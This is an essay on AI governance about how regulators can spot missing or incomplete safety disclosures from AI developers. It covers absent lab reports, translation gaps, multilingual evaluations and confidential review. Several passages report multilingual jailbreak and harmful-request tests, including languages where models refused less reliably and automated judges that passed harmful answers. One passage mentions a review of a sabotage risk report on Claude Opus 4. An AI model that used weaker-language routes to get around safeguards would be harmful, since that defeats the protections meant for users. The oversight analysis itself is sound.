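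To find such a test, a regulator would probably need to see the developer's job logs or talk to the people who ran it. UNMOVIC asked Iraq for names partly because interviews had produced valuable information in the 1990s. It then invited 28 people to private interviews in Baghdad, and at first none agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present. The AI Office could likewise ask who worked on a model's hacking tests and interview those engineers without their managers present.

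## What a missing supporting report shows

A regulator will want to read the documents behind a disclosure before it interviews engineers, but some of them may be missing. Suppose a Model Report states that an outside laboratory tested the model for biological risks and found no serious danger, but the laboratory's report isn't attached. The developer may be hiding a bad result or may have an innocent reason for omitting the report, and the regulator needs different evidence to recognise each.

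| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | No contract, invoice or computing jobs for it; the supposed testers don't remember it |
| Someone ran the test but never wrote it up | Logs, raw scores and payments, but no drafts |
| The developer has the report and is withholding it | Emails with the report attached; a copy in the laboratory's files |
| The report belongs to the laboratory | A contract that gives the laboratory control of it; confirmation from the laboratory |
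| The report exists under another name | Another document with the same dates, model version and scores |

This evidence is better at proving that a report exists than at ruling one out, since any search may miss something.

A regulator can fairly easily check whether a report exists under another name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the company's assessment of severe risks from that model and is separate from the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the newer model's known limitations. Even a single document can have two names, as with xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which is called a model card in its introduction. A regulator should therefore search for a model version, a date or a score as well as a title.

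It is harder to tell who owns a missing report. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, according to Brundage and colleagues, although some evaluators publish more details themselves. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If a developer says a confidentiality clause prevents it from sharing a report with the regulator, the regulator should ask whom the clause protects, because a developer can usually waive a clause that protects only its own secrets.

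### A count of 857 Chinese models

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had a result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety test results. To count, a result had to concern a named model and give a figure or a substantive conclusion about something like harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. The researchers also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so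 a company that released eight sizes of a model and published results only for the largest would get credit for one release out of eight. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

The count shows how little an outsider can check, but it doesn't measure how much testing the companies did. They may have tested models privately, and DeepSeek, one of the nine, says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. Third parties hold other results. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, but most of the results in its later research report are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers can't match those results to specific models, so they learn little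 from them about any one model.

China's binding rules mostly govern applications and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do, so a company that publishes nothing may have no reason to. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6% doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is more telling, and it doesn't depend on how companies divide up their models.

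### Late reports from American developers

In 2025, several American companies also released models without the usual safety report, for different reasons. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a six-page model card three weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model's full release. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

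Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking a promise to report on its models' risks and on outside testing. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). So the thin April card didn't mean that no outsider would test the model, though Google's statement didn't say when the tests took place.

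OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. OpenAI's reasoning models were better on many benchmarks. Under the computing threshold in California's SB 53, a company can no longer avoid a transparency report by pointing to a better model of its own.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and said it had run internal evaluations, but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks after the release. The company may have had results in July and not written them up, or it may have run some of the tests after the criticism. Dated test logs would show which.

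All three companies now publish these documents regularly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. The card has a log of later changes, including corrected health scores and an appendix on two smaller models. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page runs to November 2026. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card, and according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. But the list gives only one date per card, usually the date of its latest update, so it can't show whether a card was ready at launch. To check this, a regulator should save its own copy on the day of each release.

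A company can publish a model card and still do badly on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta, whose Llama 4 card was about as brief as Google's in April 2025, rose from sixth to fourth.

### What a usable report contains

A supporting report is of little use if it repeats the summary's conclusion without the details behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should include about a test of chemical or biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the danger the test is meant to measure, how the test was built and scored, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and how the company interpreted the results. The standard covers only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can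 meet every criterion if it describes the test fully.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three predate the standard. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and seven were met by none. Individual tests were documented less completely. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented in the Opus report met 11 of 23.

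Some of the missing details would have changed how readers understood the results. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of solving problems in virology labs. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had hidden. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

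*Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues' collection of about 102,000 published test results, shows that such gaps are common well beyond biology. The table combines findings from both studies.

| Missing item | What a reader can't tell without it | How often it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | What the test really measured | All three model reports |
| Full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort | All three model reports |
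| A result that would have changed the company's conclusion | Whether the model could have failed | All three model reports |
| Limit on the length of the model's output | Whether the limit cut the model off before it finished | 95.6% of published measurements |
| Temperature, a setting for randomness | How far the scores might vary between runs | 93.9% of published measurements |
| Plan and limits for a test of an AI agent | How much time and help the agent had | All such measurements |

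The typical benchmark in the collection had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on the researchers' list. Many of the results come from leaderboards, which rarely have room for such details, so the gaps in full reports are probably smaller.

Reuel and colleagues also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none. Both figures are low, but the gap suggests that a regulator may learn more from an outside laboratory's report than from the developer's. The regulator will rarely find a second published report for comparison, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

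McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details, such as questions about weapons, are too dangerous to publish. They recommend that the developer show these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. Readers then at least know that someone outside the company has seen what was withheld.

### Reports on models used inside the company

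Supporting reports are especially likely to be missing for models that a company uses internally, because there is no launch to prompt a system card. California law requires summaries of the risks from such use but doesn't specify in any detail what they must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who oversees them. Developers would report whenever their use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

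If a company can answer only four questions, they would ask which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it will respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. OpenAI already answers part of this in the Astra card, which describes the restrictions and monitoring it applied before its staff could use the model widely.

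Charnock and colleagues expect that companies will first have to compile an inventory of their internal models. They considered asking for the number of internal deployments but gave it a lower priority than information about what the models do. That ranking is reasonable for judging danger, but the number deserves a higher priority when checking completeness, because a regulator who knows that a company has nine internal deployments can notice that it has reported on only seven.

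They acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic for internal models, because few outsiders have information that could contradict the record. METR is an exception, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026.

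### The Tamiflu trials

The case of the influenza drug Tamiflu shows what can change when reviewers obtain the reports behind published summaries. Governments stockpiled the drug partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and reported 59% fewer hospital admissions among people with influenza. Only two of the ten trials had been published in full in medical journals.

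In 2006, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, relied on the article when they concluded that the drug reduced complications. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had not seen the eight unpublished trials. The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked the articles' authors for the data, but the authors no longer had it and referred them to Roche. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers would not sign. In December 2009 the reviewers withdrew their conclusion about complications because they couldn't verify it, not because they had found it to be false.

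They spent the next four years trying to get the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies prepare for regulators. These often run to thousands of pages per trial. Roche first sent parts of ten reports. The European Medicines Agency released more than 25,000 pages in 2011, and Roche supplied the full reports in 2013.

The full reports contained information that the articles had left out. The two most cited published trials reported no serious harms from the drug, but their full reports listed ten serious adverse events, three of which might have been related to it. The full reports also showed that most trials had no strict definition of pneumonia, so a reported drop in cases was weak evidence that the drug prevented it.

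In 2014 the reviewers concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting in some people. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. By then the British government had spent £424 million stockpiling the drug.

The argument continued after the full data became available. In 2015 another team, with funding from Roche, analysed individual patients' records and found that among people with confirmed influenza, those who took the drug had fewer hospital admissions. Jefferson's team had counted everyone who received it, because they suspected the drug affected the test for infection. This was a disagreement about method, which nobody could have had in 2009. Other scientists could judge it because they knew what each team had done.

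An AI regulator could face the same situation if a Model Report cites ten outside studies and includes only two of them. Like Jefferson's team, it may find that the people named on a study never held the data.

### What a regulator can do

The regulator should first ask the developer for the report, and describe it broadly enough that the developer can't withhold it because it has a different title. The request should cover any document that records the laboratory's tests of the model, including drafts, slides and raw scores. The regulator should also ask for the laboratory's contract, which will show what the laboratory agreed to deliver and who controls the result.

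If the developer replies that there is no report, the regulator should ask a named executive to confirm this in a signed statement, under oath where the law allows. The AI Act doesn't mention oaths, but a false or incomplete answer to a formal request can already lead to a fine. The executive should specify who searched, where and for what, because failing to find a report doesn't prove that the laboratory never wrote one. A copy could still turn up on a server that nobody had searched.

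Next, the regulator can ask the laboratory, which is the best way to find out whether the developer withheld a report or summarised it too favourably. Article 91 doesn't cover the laboratory, which may also worry about breaching its contract, so the regulator should ask the developer for written permission for the laboratory to answer. OpenAI told Reuters that its evaluators may disclose whether the company made major redactions. An evaluator with that right could at least tell the regulator that something is missing.

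If nobody can supply the report, the regulator can repeat the test. It would need the version of the model that the laboratory used, along with the questions and settings, which are often missing. Even then, a new test would not show what the laboratory found.

The last option is to treat the claim as unsupported, as Jefferson's team did in 2009. The regulator sets aside the sentence about the laboratory and asks whether the remaining evidence justifies the developer's conclusion. It may if the developer also ran thorough tests of its own, but not if the laboratory's finding was the main reason for calling the model safe. When a release is only days away, the regulator should set the claim aside at once and restore it if the report arrives.

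### When an adverse inference is fair

A regulator goes further if it concludes that the missing report is unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith wouldn't produce them, the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. The goldsmith could have corrected this assumption by showing the stones.

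Economists similarly argue that all but the worst companies will publish their results if they can prove them, publishing has no drawbacks, and readers know that every company has a result. The company with the best result will publish it. Readers will then think less of the companies that stay silent, so the one with the next-best result will publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This argument often doesn't apply to AI developers, because publishing often has drawbacks for them and readers often don't know whether they have a result.

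A missing report is much stronger evidence of a serious finding when the developer has no good reason to withhold it. Suppose 20 of 100 outside reports contain a serious finding, and developers withhold 18 of those 20. If they also withhold 48 of the 80 harmless reports to protect trade secrets, 66 reports are missing, and 27% of them contain a serious finding. If the regulator offers to read the reports under strict confidentiality, and developers still withhold the 18 serious reports but only four harmless ones, 22 are missing, and 82% of them contain a serious finding.

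A regulator can fairly draw an adverse inference from a missing report only if there is good evidence that the report exists and that the developer can obtain it. The regulator must also have asked for it specifically, allowed enough time and offered a safe way to share it, and the developer must have given no credible reason for refusing. Similarly, when a foreign company withholds data on its prices, American trade officials may assume facts unfavourable to the company only if it failed to cooperate to the best of its ability.

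Regulators need more caution with deleted records, because companies delete files routinely. Since 2015, American federal courts have been allowed to presume that lost electronic files were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. If a developer deletes all its test logs after 90 days, one missing log shows little. It shows much more if the developer kept the others or deleted that one after the regulator asked for it.

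None of the 2025 cases would clearly have passed this test, because no regulator had made a formal request. The 813 Chinese releases without a disclosure certainly don't pass it. Iraq's missing anthrax records are another reason for caution, because the gap was suspicious but did not mean that Iraq had a hidden stockpile.

The regulator should also limit its inference to the subject of the missing report. If a developer refuses to hand over a study of biological risks, the regulator can reasonably treat the model as biologically dangerous and insist on stronger safeguards until the developer produces the study. It shouldn't conclude that the model is also good at hacking. If the developer had a duty to supply the study, refusing is itself a breach, so the regulator doesn't need to guess what the study contains to fine the developer.

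## How material in several languages is checked

A regulator may obtain a missing report in a language its staff can't read. Few Chinese developers publish safety results, so the AI Office would learn about their tests mainly from internal files, many of them in Chinese. An American company may also hold material in other languages, such as a Japanese contractor's notes.

If a developer tests its model only in English but the model answers in dozens of languages, translating the documents won't help regulators check the other languages, because there are no results for them.

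### What EU law requires

The clearest EU rule on languages is in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company that responds to the Commission's preliminary findings must write its observations in an official EU language. It must send supporting documents in their original language and, if that isn't an official EU language, add a "faithful translation" into one that is. The European Union's *Regulation No 1* (1958), as amended, lists 24 official languages, which do not include Chinese, Japanese or Arabic.

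A company can therefore submit a Finnish test log as it is but has to translate a Chinese one. It could translate the Chinese log into Portuguese even if it writes its observations in English. In merger cases, the Commission's rules require a translation into the language of the proceeding. The AI regulation doesn't require a certified translator. But everything the company submits at this stage must be correct, complete and not misleading, so a translation that leaves out a paragraph would probably break the rules even with the Chinese original attached.

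This rule applies only late in a case, and only to documents that the company chooses to send in its defence. It doesn't cover Model Reports or answers to earlier requests for information. Article 91 sets no language for those answers, and the provisions on Model Reports in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the EU Code's safety chapter, set none for the reports. By contrast, Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give a national authority documents in an official language that it can easily understand.

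Under Regulation No 1, anyone under a member state's jurisdiction may write to the EU's institutions in any official language and receive a reply in the same one. The rule less clearly covers a developer in California or Hangzhou, although such a developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The regulation also doesn't mention translations of existing documents. A developer could answer an Article 91 request with 9,000 untranslated Chinese files and argue that its answer was complete. To prevent this, the Commission could ask in each request for the originals, an index in English and translations of any files it selects.

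### How a translation can hide a gap

Suppose a test report in Chinese records that the model broke into a network once in 100 attempts. If the English translation leaves out that sentence, it still reads smoothly, and an official who reads only English has no reason to suspect a gap. The translator may have left it out by mistake, or the developer may have sent an earlier draft for translation.

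Inconsistent terms cause subtler problems. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so one translator may write "safety test" and another "security test" for the same test. An official would then think the developer had run two. A translator can also use "hacking test" for both a written quiz about hacking and an attack on a practice network. An official who finds only the quiz results may then believe she has the results of the attack. Translators can also misread numbers. The Chinese unit 万 means ten thousand, so "1.2万" attempts means 12,000, but a translator who mistakes the unit for a thousand will write 1,200.

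A search can miss files for similar reasons. If an official searches for "jailbreak", the usual term for tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, she will find Chinese files in which engineers used the English word but miss those that use the Chinese word, 越狱. She may conclude from the few Chinese files she finds that the search works in both languages. Written Chinese also has no spaces between words, so software that splits text at spaces can miss a term even when she types it correctly.

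Government AI institutes have run into translation problems in their own work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in nine languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed, and the mismatch occasionally made the tool fail. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin instead, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

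### Checking a translation

When a document has been translated, the regulator should treat the original as authoritative. An official who relies on a translated passage should record where the passage appears in the original, so that a colleague who reads the original language can check the translation.

She can then align the two versions section by section. She can do part of this without knowing Chinese, by counting the headings and tables in each version and checking that every date, figure and model number in the original also appears in the translation. In 1996 the computer scientist Dan Melamed described a program that automates a similar comparison. It finds matching words in the two texts and plots each one's position in the original against its position in the translation. The points normally lie near a diagonal line. Where the translator has left out a page, the line has a step,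 because the position in the original advances by a page while the position in the translation stays the same.

A sentence missing from the translation may be too short to produce a visible step. To look for such gaps, a language model can list the facts in each original passage and check whether the translation contains them. This approach worked best in the study of doctors' notes. A person who reads both languages should still check the gaps the model flags.

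Before translation begins, the regulator should write a glossary that gives one English term for each technical term in the original, including the developer's nicknames for its tests. Translators can add new terms, but they shouldn't change the translation of a term already in the glossary.

A second translator should then translate a random sample of passages without seeing the first version. This is a good way to find out whether the first translator was generally careless, but it will probably miss a single omitted sentence. Aligning the whole document with its translation is a better way to find such an omission.

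The regulator also has to vet its translators and translation software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that dangerous technical details can leak through unvetted translators and translation services.

### Measuring missed files in each language

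An elusion test, which estimates how many relevant files a search missed, can give a reassuring result even if the search barely works in one language. For example, a developer might hand over files that include 10,000 about hacking tests, 9,500 in English and 500 in Chinese.

| Language | Relevant files | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,500 | 9,310 | 190 | 98% |
| Chinese | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
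| Both | 10,000 | 9,410 | 590 | 94% |

The search missed four out of five relevant Chinese files, even though its overall recall was 94%. If the log of the successful hacking test is in Chinese, the official probably doesn't have it.

An ordinary elusion test might not reveal this. Suppose the search set aside 180,000 files, including 9,000 in Chinese. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about 75 Chinese files. Typically, three of those would be relevant, as would one or two of the English files. From those totals, the team would correctly estimate that overall recall was about 94%. It might notice that most of the missed files were Chinese, but from three relevant files out of 75, it could estimate only that Chinese recall was between about 9% and 57%.

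The team should instead sort the files by language and sample each group separately. A sample of 1,500 from the 9,000 Chinese files would contain about 67 relevant ones. From that sample, the team could estimate that Chinese recall is between roughly 17% and 24%, which is clearly too low. At two minutes per file, reviewing the sample would take someone who reads Chinese about 50 hours. The team could then search both the Chinese originals, using glossary terms, and a machine translation, and test the combined search on a fresh sample. Files that mix the two languages should go into their own group, or at least into the Chinese one.

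### Whether safeguards hold in other languages

Tests of whether models can help with weapons or advanced hacking are mostly in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. This matters because people who want to misuse a model can ask in any language it works in, including one in which it refuses less reliably.

The joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe is the broadest test of this by governments. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with institutes or government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They gave the prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and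 native speakers judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result. The differences were larger for some kinds of request. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Both models date from 2024, and the institutes mostly analysed a single run in each language, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

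Translating the prompts wasn't always enough to make a fair comparison. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluators judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested anything harmful.

In the later exercise with AI agents, safety differed widely between languages but without a consistent pattern. Seah and colleagues report that one model handled between about 33% and 57% of the fraud and data-leak tasks safely, depending on the language, and the other between about 14% and 35%. Together, the two models handled about 40% of tasks safely in English and roughly 35% across all nine languages. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so the English figure has a margin of error of about five points. English was ahead for only one of the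 models. The scoring also counted some technical failures on harmless tasks as unsafe, which makes it harder to distinguish how safe a model is in a language from how well it works in that language.

A larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found that models can even be least safe in English. It collected 1.9 million responses from five families of models to harmful requests in ten languages. The study tested 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with different settings for randomness. Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Only about 2% of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand the request, so incomprehension doesn't explain the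 difference. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

A developer can't estimate its results in other languages by subtracting a standard amount from its English results, because even the direction of the difference varies between models and between kinds of request.

### Whether automated scoring works in each language

Developers often use another language model to score answers, because people can't read them all. In the first joint exercise, the automated judge's ratings differed from the human evaluators' on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. If every difference in Japanese had been of this kind, a developer relying on the judge would have overstated the share of safe answers by about 19 percentage points.

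The judges did worse with agents, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. That guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but the same check makes sense for them. The Frontier Model Forum would repeat the check for each language. This requires native speakers, who also need technical expertise for tests on weapons. The network can share these people between countries, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote new fraud tasks but did not run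 the models.

### What English-only tests leave open

If a Model Report contains only English tests, a regulator can't tell whether the model would refuse the same requests in Arabic or Korean. The report may also understate what the model can do. A Frontier Model Forum brief points out that some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so a model may give better help when it draws on those sources. That is plausible, but the brief doesn't measure the effect.

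A report that contains only English test results can be complete. The EU Code requires developers to report all relevant results, and a developer that tested only in English has no results in other languages to report. If the developer also tested in Korean and left those results out, the report is incomplete, but a reader cannot tell this from the English results.

The Code's rules on evaluations don't list any languages, but they require developers to match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model and the way customers will use it. A developer that expects attackers to write in Russian would have trouble meeting that standard with English tests alone. Governments have otherwise relied on voluntary commitments. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers made a non-binding commitment to evaluate their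 models in several languages at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask a developer which languages it used in each test, what the results were in each language and who checked the scoring. It should ask for each language's results separately because an average can hide poor results in one language. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests in nine languages and 60% in a tenth refuses 94% on average. The office could then compare the answer with the list of supported languages that California requires developers to publish, and run its own tests in some of the languages the developer left out.

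## Whether secrecy and a full check can be reconciled

A developer that sends the AI Office its results in every language may still object to anyone else reading them. Suppose the public version of its report describes ten tests in which the model failed at hacking, followed by half a page blacked out. The redacted text may describe the steps of an attack, which nobody should publish, or an eleventh test in which the model succeeded. A reader can't tell which, so somebody outside the company has to see the full text.

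### What developers want to protect

| Material | Harm if the developer publishes it | What the same redaction could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals copy them | The model is so different from the last one that old test results no longer apply |
| Security details, such as how staff monitor AI agents | Thieves learn where the gaps are | The monitoring covers few of the agents |
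| Dangerous findings, such as a working attack | Attackers use them | The model can carry out the attack |
| Personal data, such as customers' chats | Customers lose their privacy | The model harmed a customer |

A developer can often withhold a secret and still disclose what a checker needs. It can replace a name with "customer A", or report that a model broke into a network in 3 of 100 attempts without giving the steps. This is harder with trade secrets, because the secret may be what the checker needs. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

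METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage people's work. Anthropic had redacted from the public version some evidence that the model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one. METR agreed that rivals could benefit from the details, but its conclusion depended partly on them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the model, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing even though they can't see the estimate.

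### Confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. A developer therefore has a weak case for withholding a document from the AI Office only because it contains a trade secret.

The same article could hinder a search for omissions. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could argue that a log of every test run is more than the office needs, and the office would have to explain that it can't look for missing tests without one. The deletion rule is the bigger worry, since inspectors noticed the missing table in Iraq's declaration only because they had kept the earlier copy. The office could address this by recording, when it receives a Model Report, that it will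 need the report for comparison as long as the model is on the market.

Before the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate models, its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires it to assess whether the expert has, or can use, suitable security protocols. The Commission can dismiss an expert who stops protecting confidential information.

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify the redactions in their public documents, but it doesn't clearly require them to mark where they cut text or how much. A developer could write at the front that it had removed some security details, and readers wouldn't know whether it had cut a sentence or a chapter. The Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation, since the developer must keep it for five years, but no official routinely compares the two versions.

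In Illinois, the auditor will read the full text, on the developer's premises if the developer insists. The developer may also restrict copying and require a confidentiality agreement, according to METR's summary of the laws. It must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The state automatically receives only a redacted copy, though its officials may request access to the report. Unless they see the full text, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what was redacted. The act doesn't specifically require the auditor to give an opinion on the redactions.

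### Ways to read a confidential report

A cleared reviewer is a named person who is allowed to see confidential material under set conditions. The reviewer does not need a government security clearance, though some may have one. Regulators can arrange this access in several ways and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who can confirm that the developer removed nothing relevant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
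| Full text for the regulator, redacted version for the public | The regulator's staff | The office has few staff, and the public has to trust them |
| Named outside experts bound by written terms | The experts, if the terms let them say so | The developer may choose them or control what they publish |
| Reading on the developer's premises | The auditor or expert, for the files she is shown | The developer runs the computers she reads on |
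| A secure room run by the regulator | Anyone the regulator admits | Reading is slow, and specialists have to travel |
| Reviewers with government clearance | The reviewers, including for classified material | They are scarce and can say least in public |

In all of these arrangements, a reviewer with both versions can check whether the redacted passages contain anything the public needed to know. To check whether the full version is complete, she also needs the test logs or other source records, because the developer may have left the eleventh test out of both versions.

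An auditor who reads files on the developer's premises may reveal what she suspects if the company's computers record which files she opens. Limits on copying also stop her from comparing this year's files with last year's. She could get around this by taking away only a hash of each file, a short string that changes whenever the file does. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it lets her check a year later whether the file is the same.

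Secure reading rooms work for short documents but are impractical for very large disclosures. From February 2016, members of the German parliament could read drafts of a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States in a guarded room, without their phones and for two hours at a time. Under the same time limit, an official who spent two minutes on each file could read 60 files in a session and would need more than 3,300 sessions to read a disclosure of 200,000.

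Reviewers can read most of an AI developer's secrets without a government clearance because those secrets are commercial, but they need one for classified intelligence about weapons or hackers. The EU Code lets a developer redact its Model Report where national security law requires it, and the AI Office's staff can't check the redacted passages. An American official with the right clearance could check them, but she would need her government's permission to tell the Commission what she found.

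Companies have some reason to want few readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and 39% with fifty. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March. It also reported that attackers had probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

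### The EU's terms of disclosure

The Commission's implementing regulation sets detailed terms for restricted reading, though for a different purpose. When the Commission formally accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the developer has a right to see the evidence to defend itself. But the file may contain other companies' secrets, such as a rival's test results. The Commission therefore gives the developer redacted copies of the documents the accusation relies on, and normally lets only the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the whole file unredacted.

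The developer has to name these people in advance, and none of them may be its employees. They can't show the documents or describe their contents to anyone who hasn't signed the terms, including their own client. They can use what they read only for the case and related proceedings. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both that person and the developer must tell the Commission. The Commission decides how long they have to read the documents, and whether they read them electronically or at its offices.

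If an outside expert finds a passage that her client needs to answer, she has a week to ask for a version with the secrets removed, or for permission to let more people read it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from outside experts if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's value to the defence.

These readers work for the accused company, so they will look for documents that help it rather than for omissions. Similar terms would suit reviewers who work for the public, but the Commission would have to change at least one term, because a reviewer who may not describe a document to outsiders can't tell the public whether its redactions are fair. The Commission would also need another legal basis, because the existing terms apply only to the file in a case against a developer.

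### A redaction log

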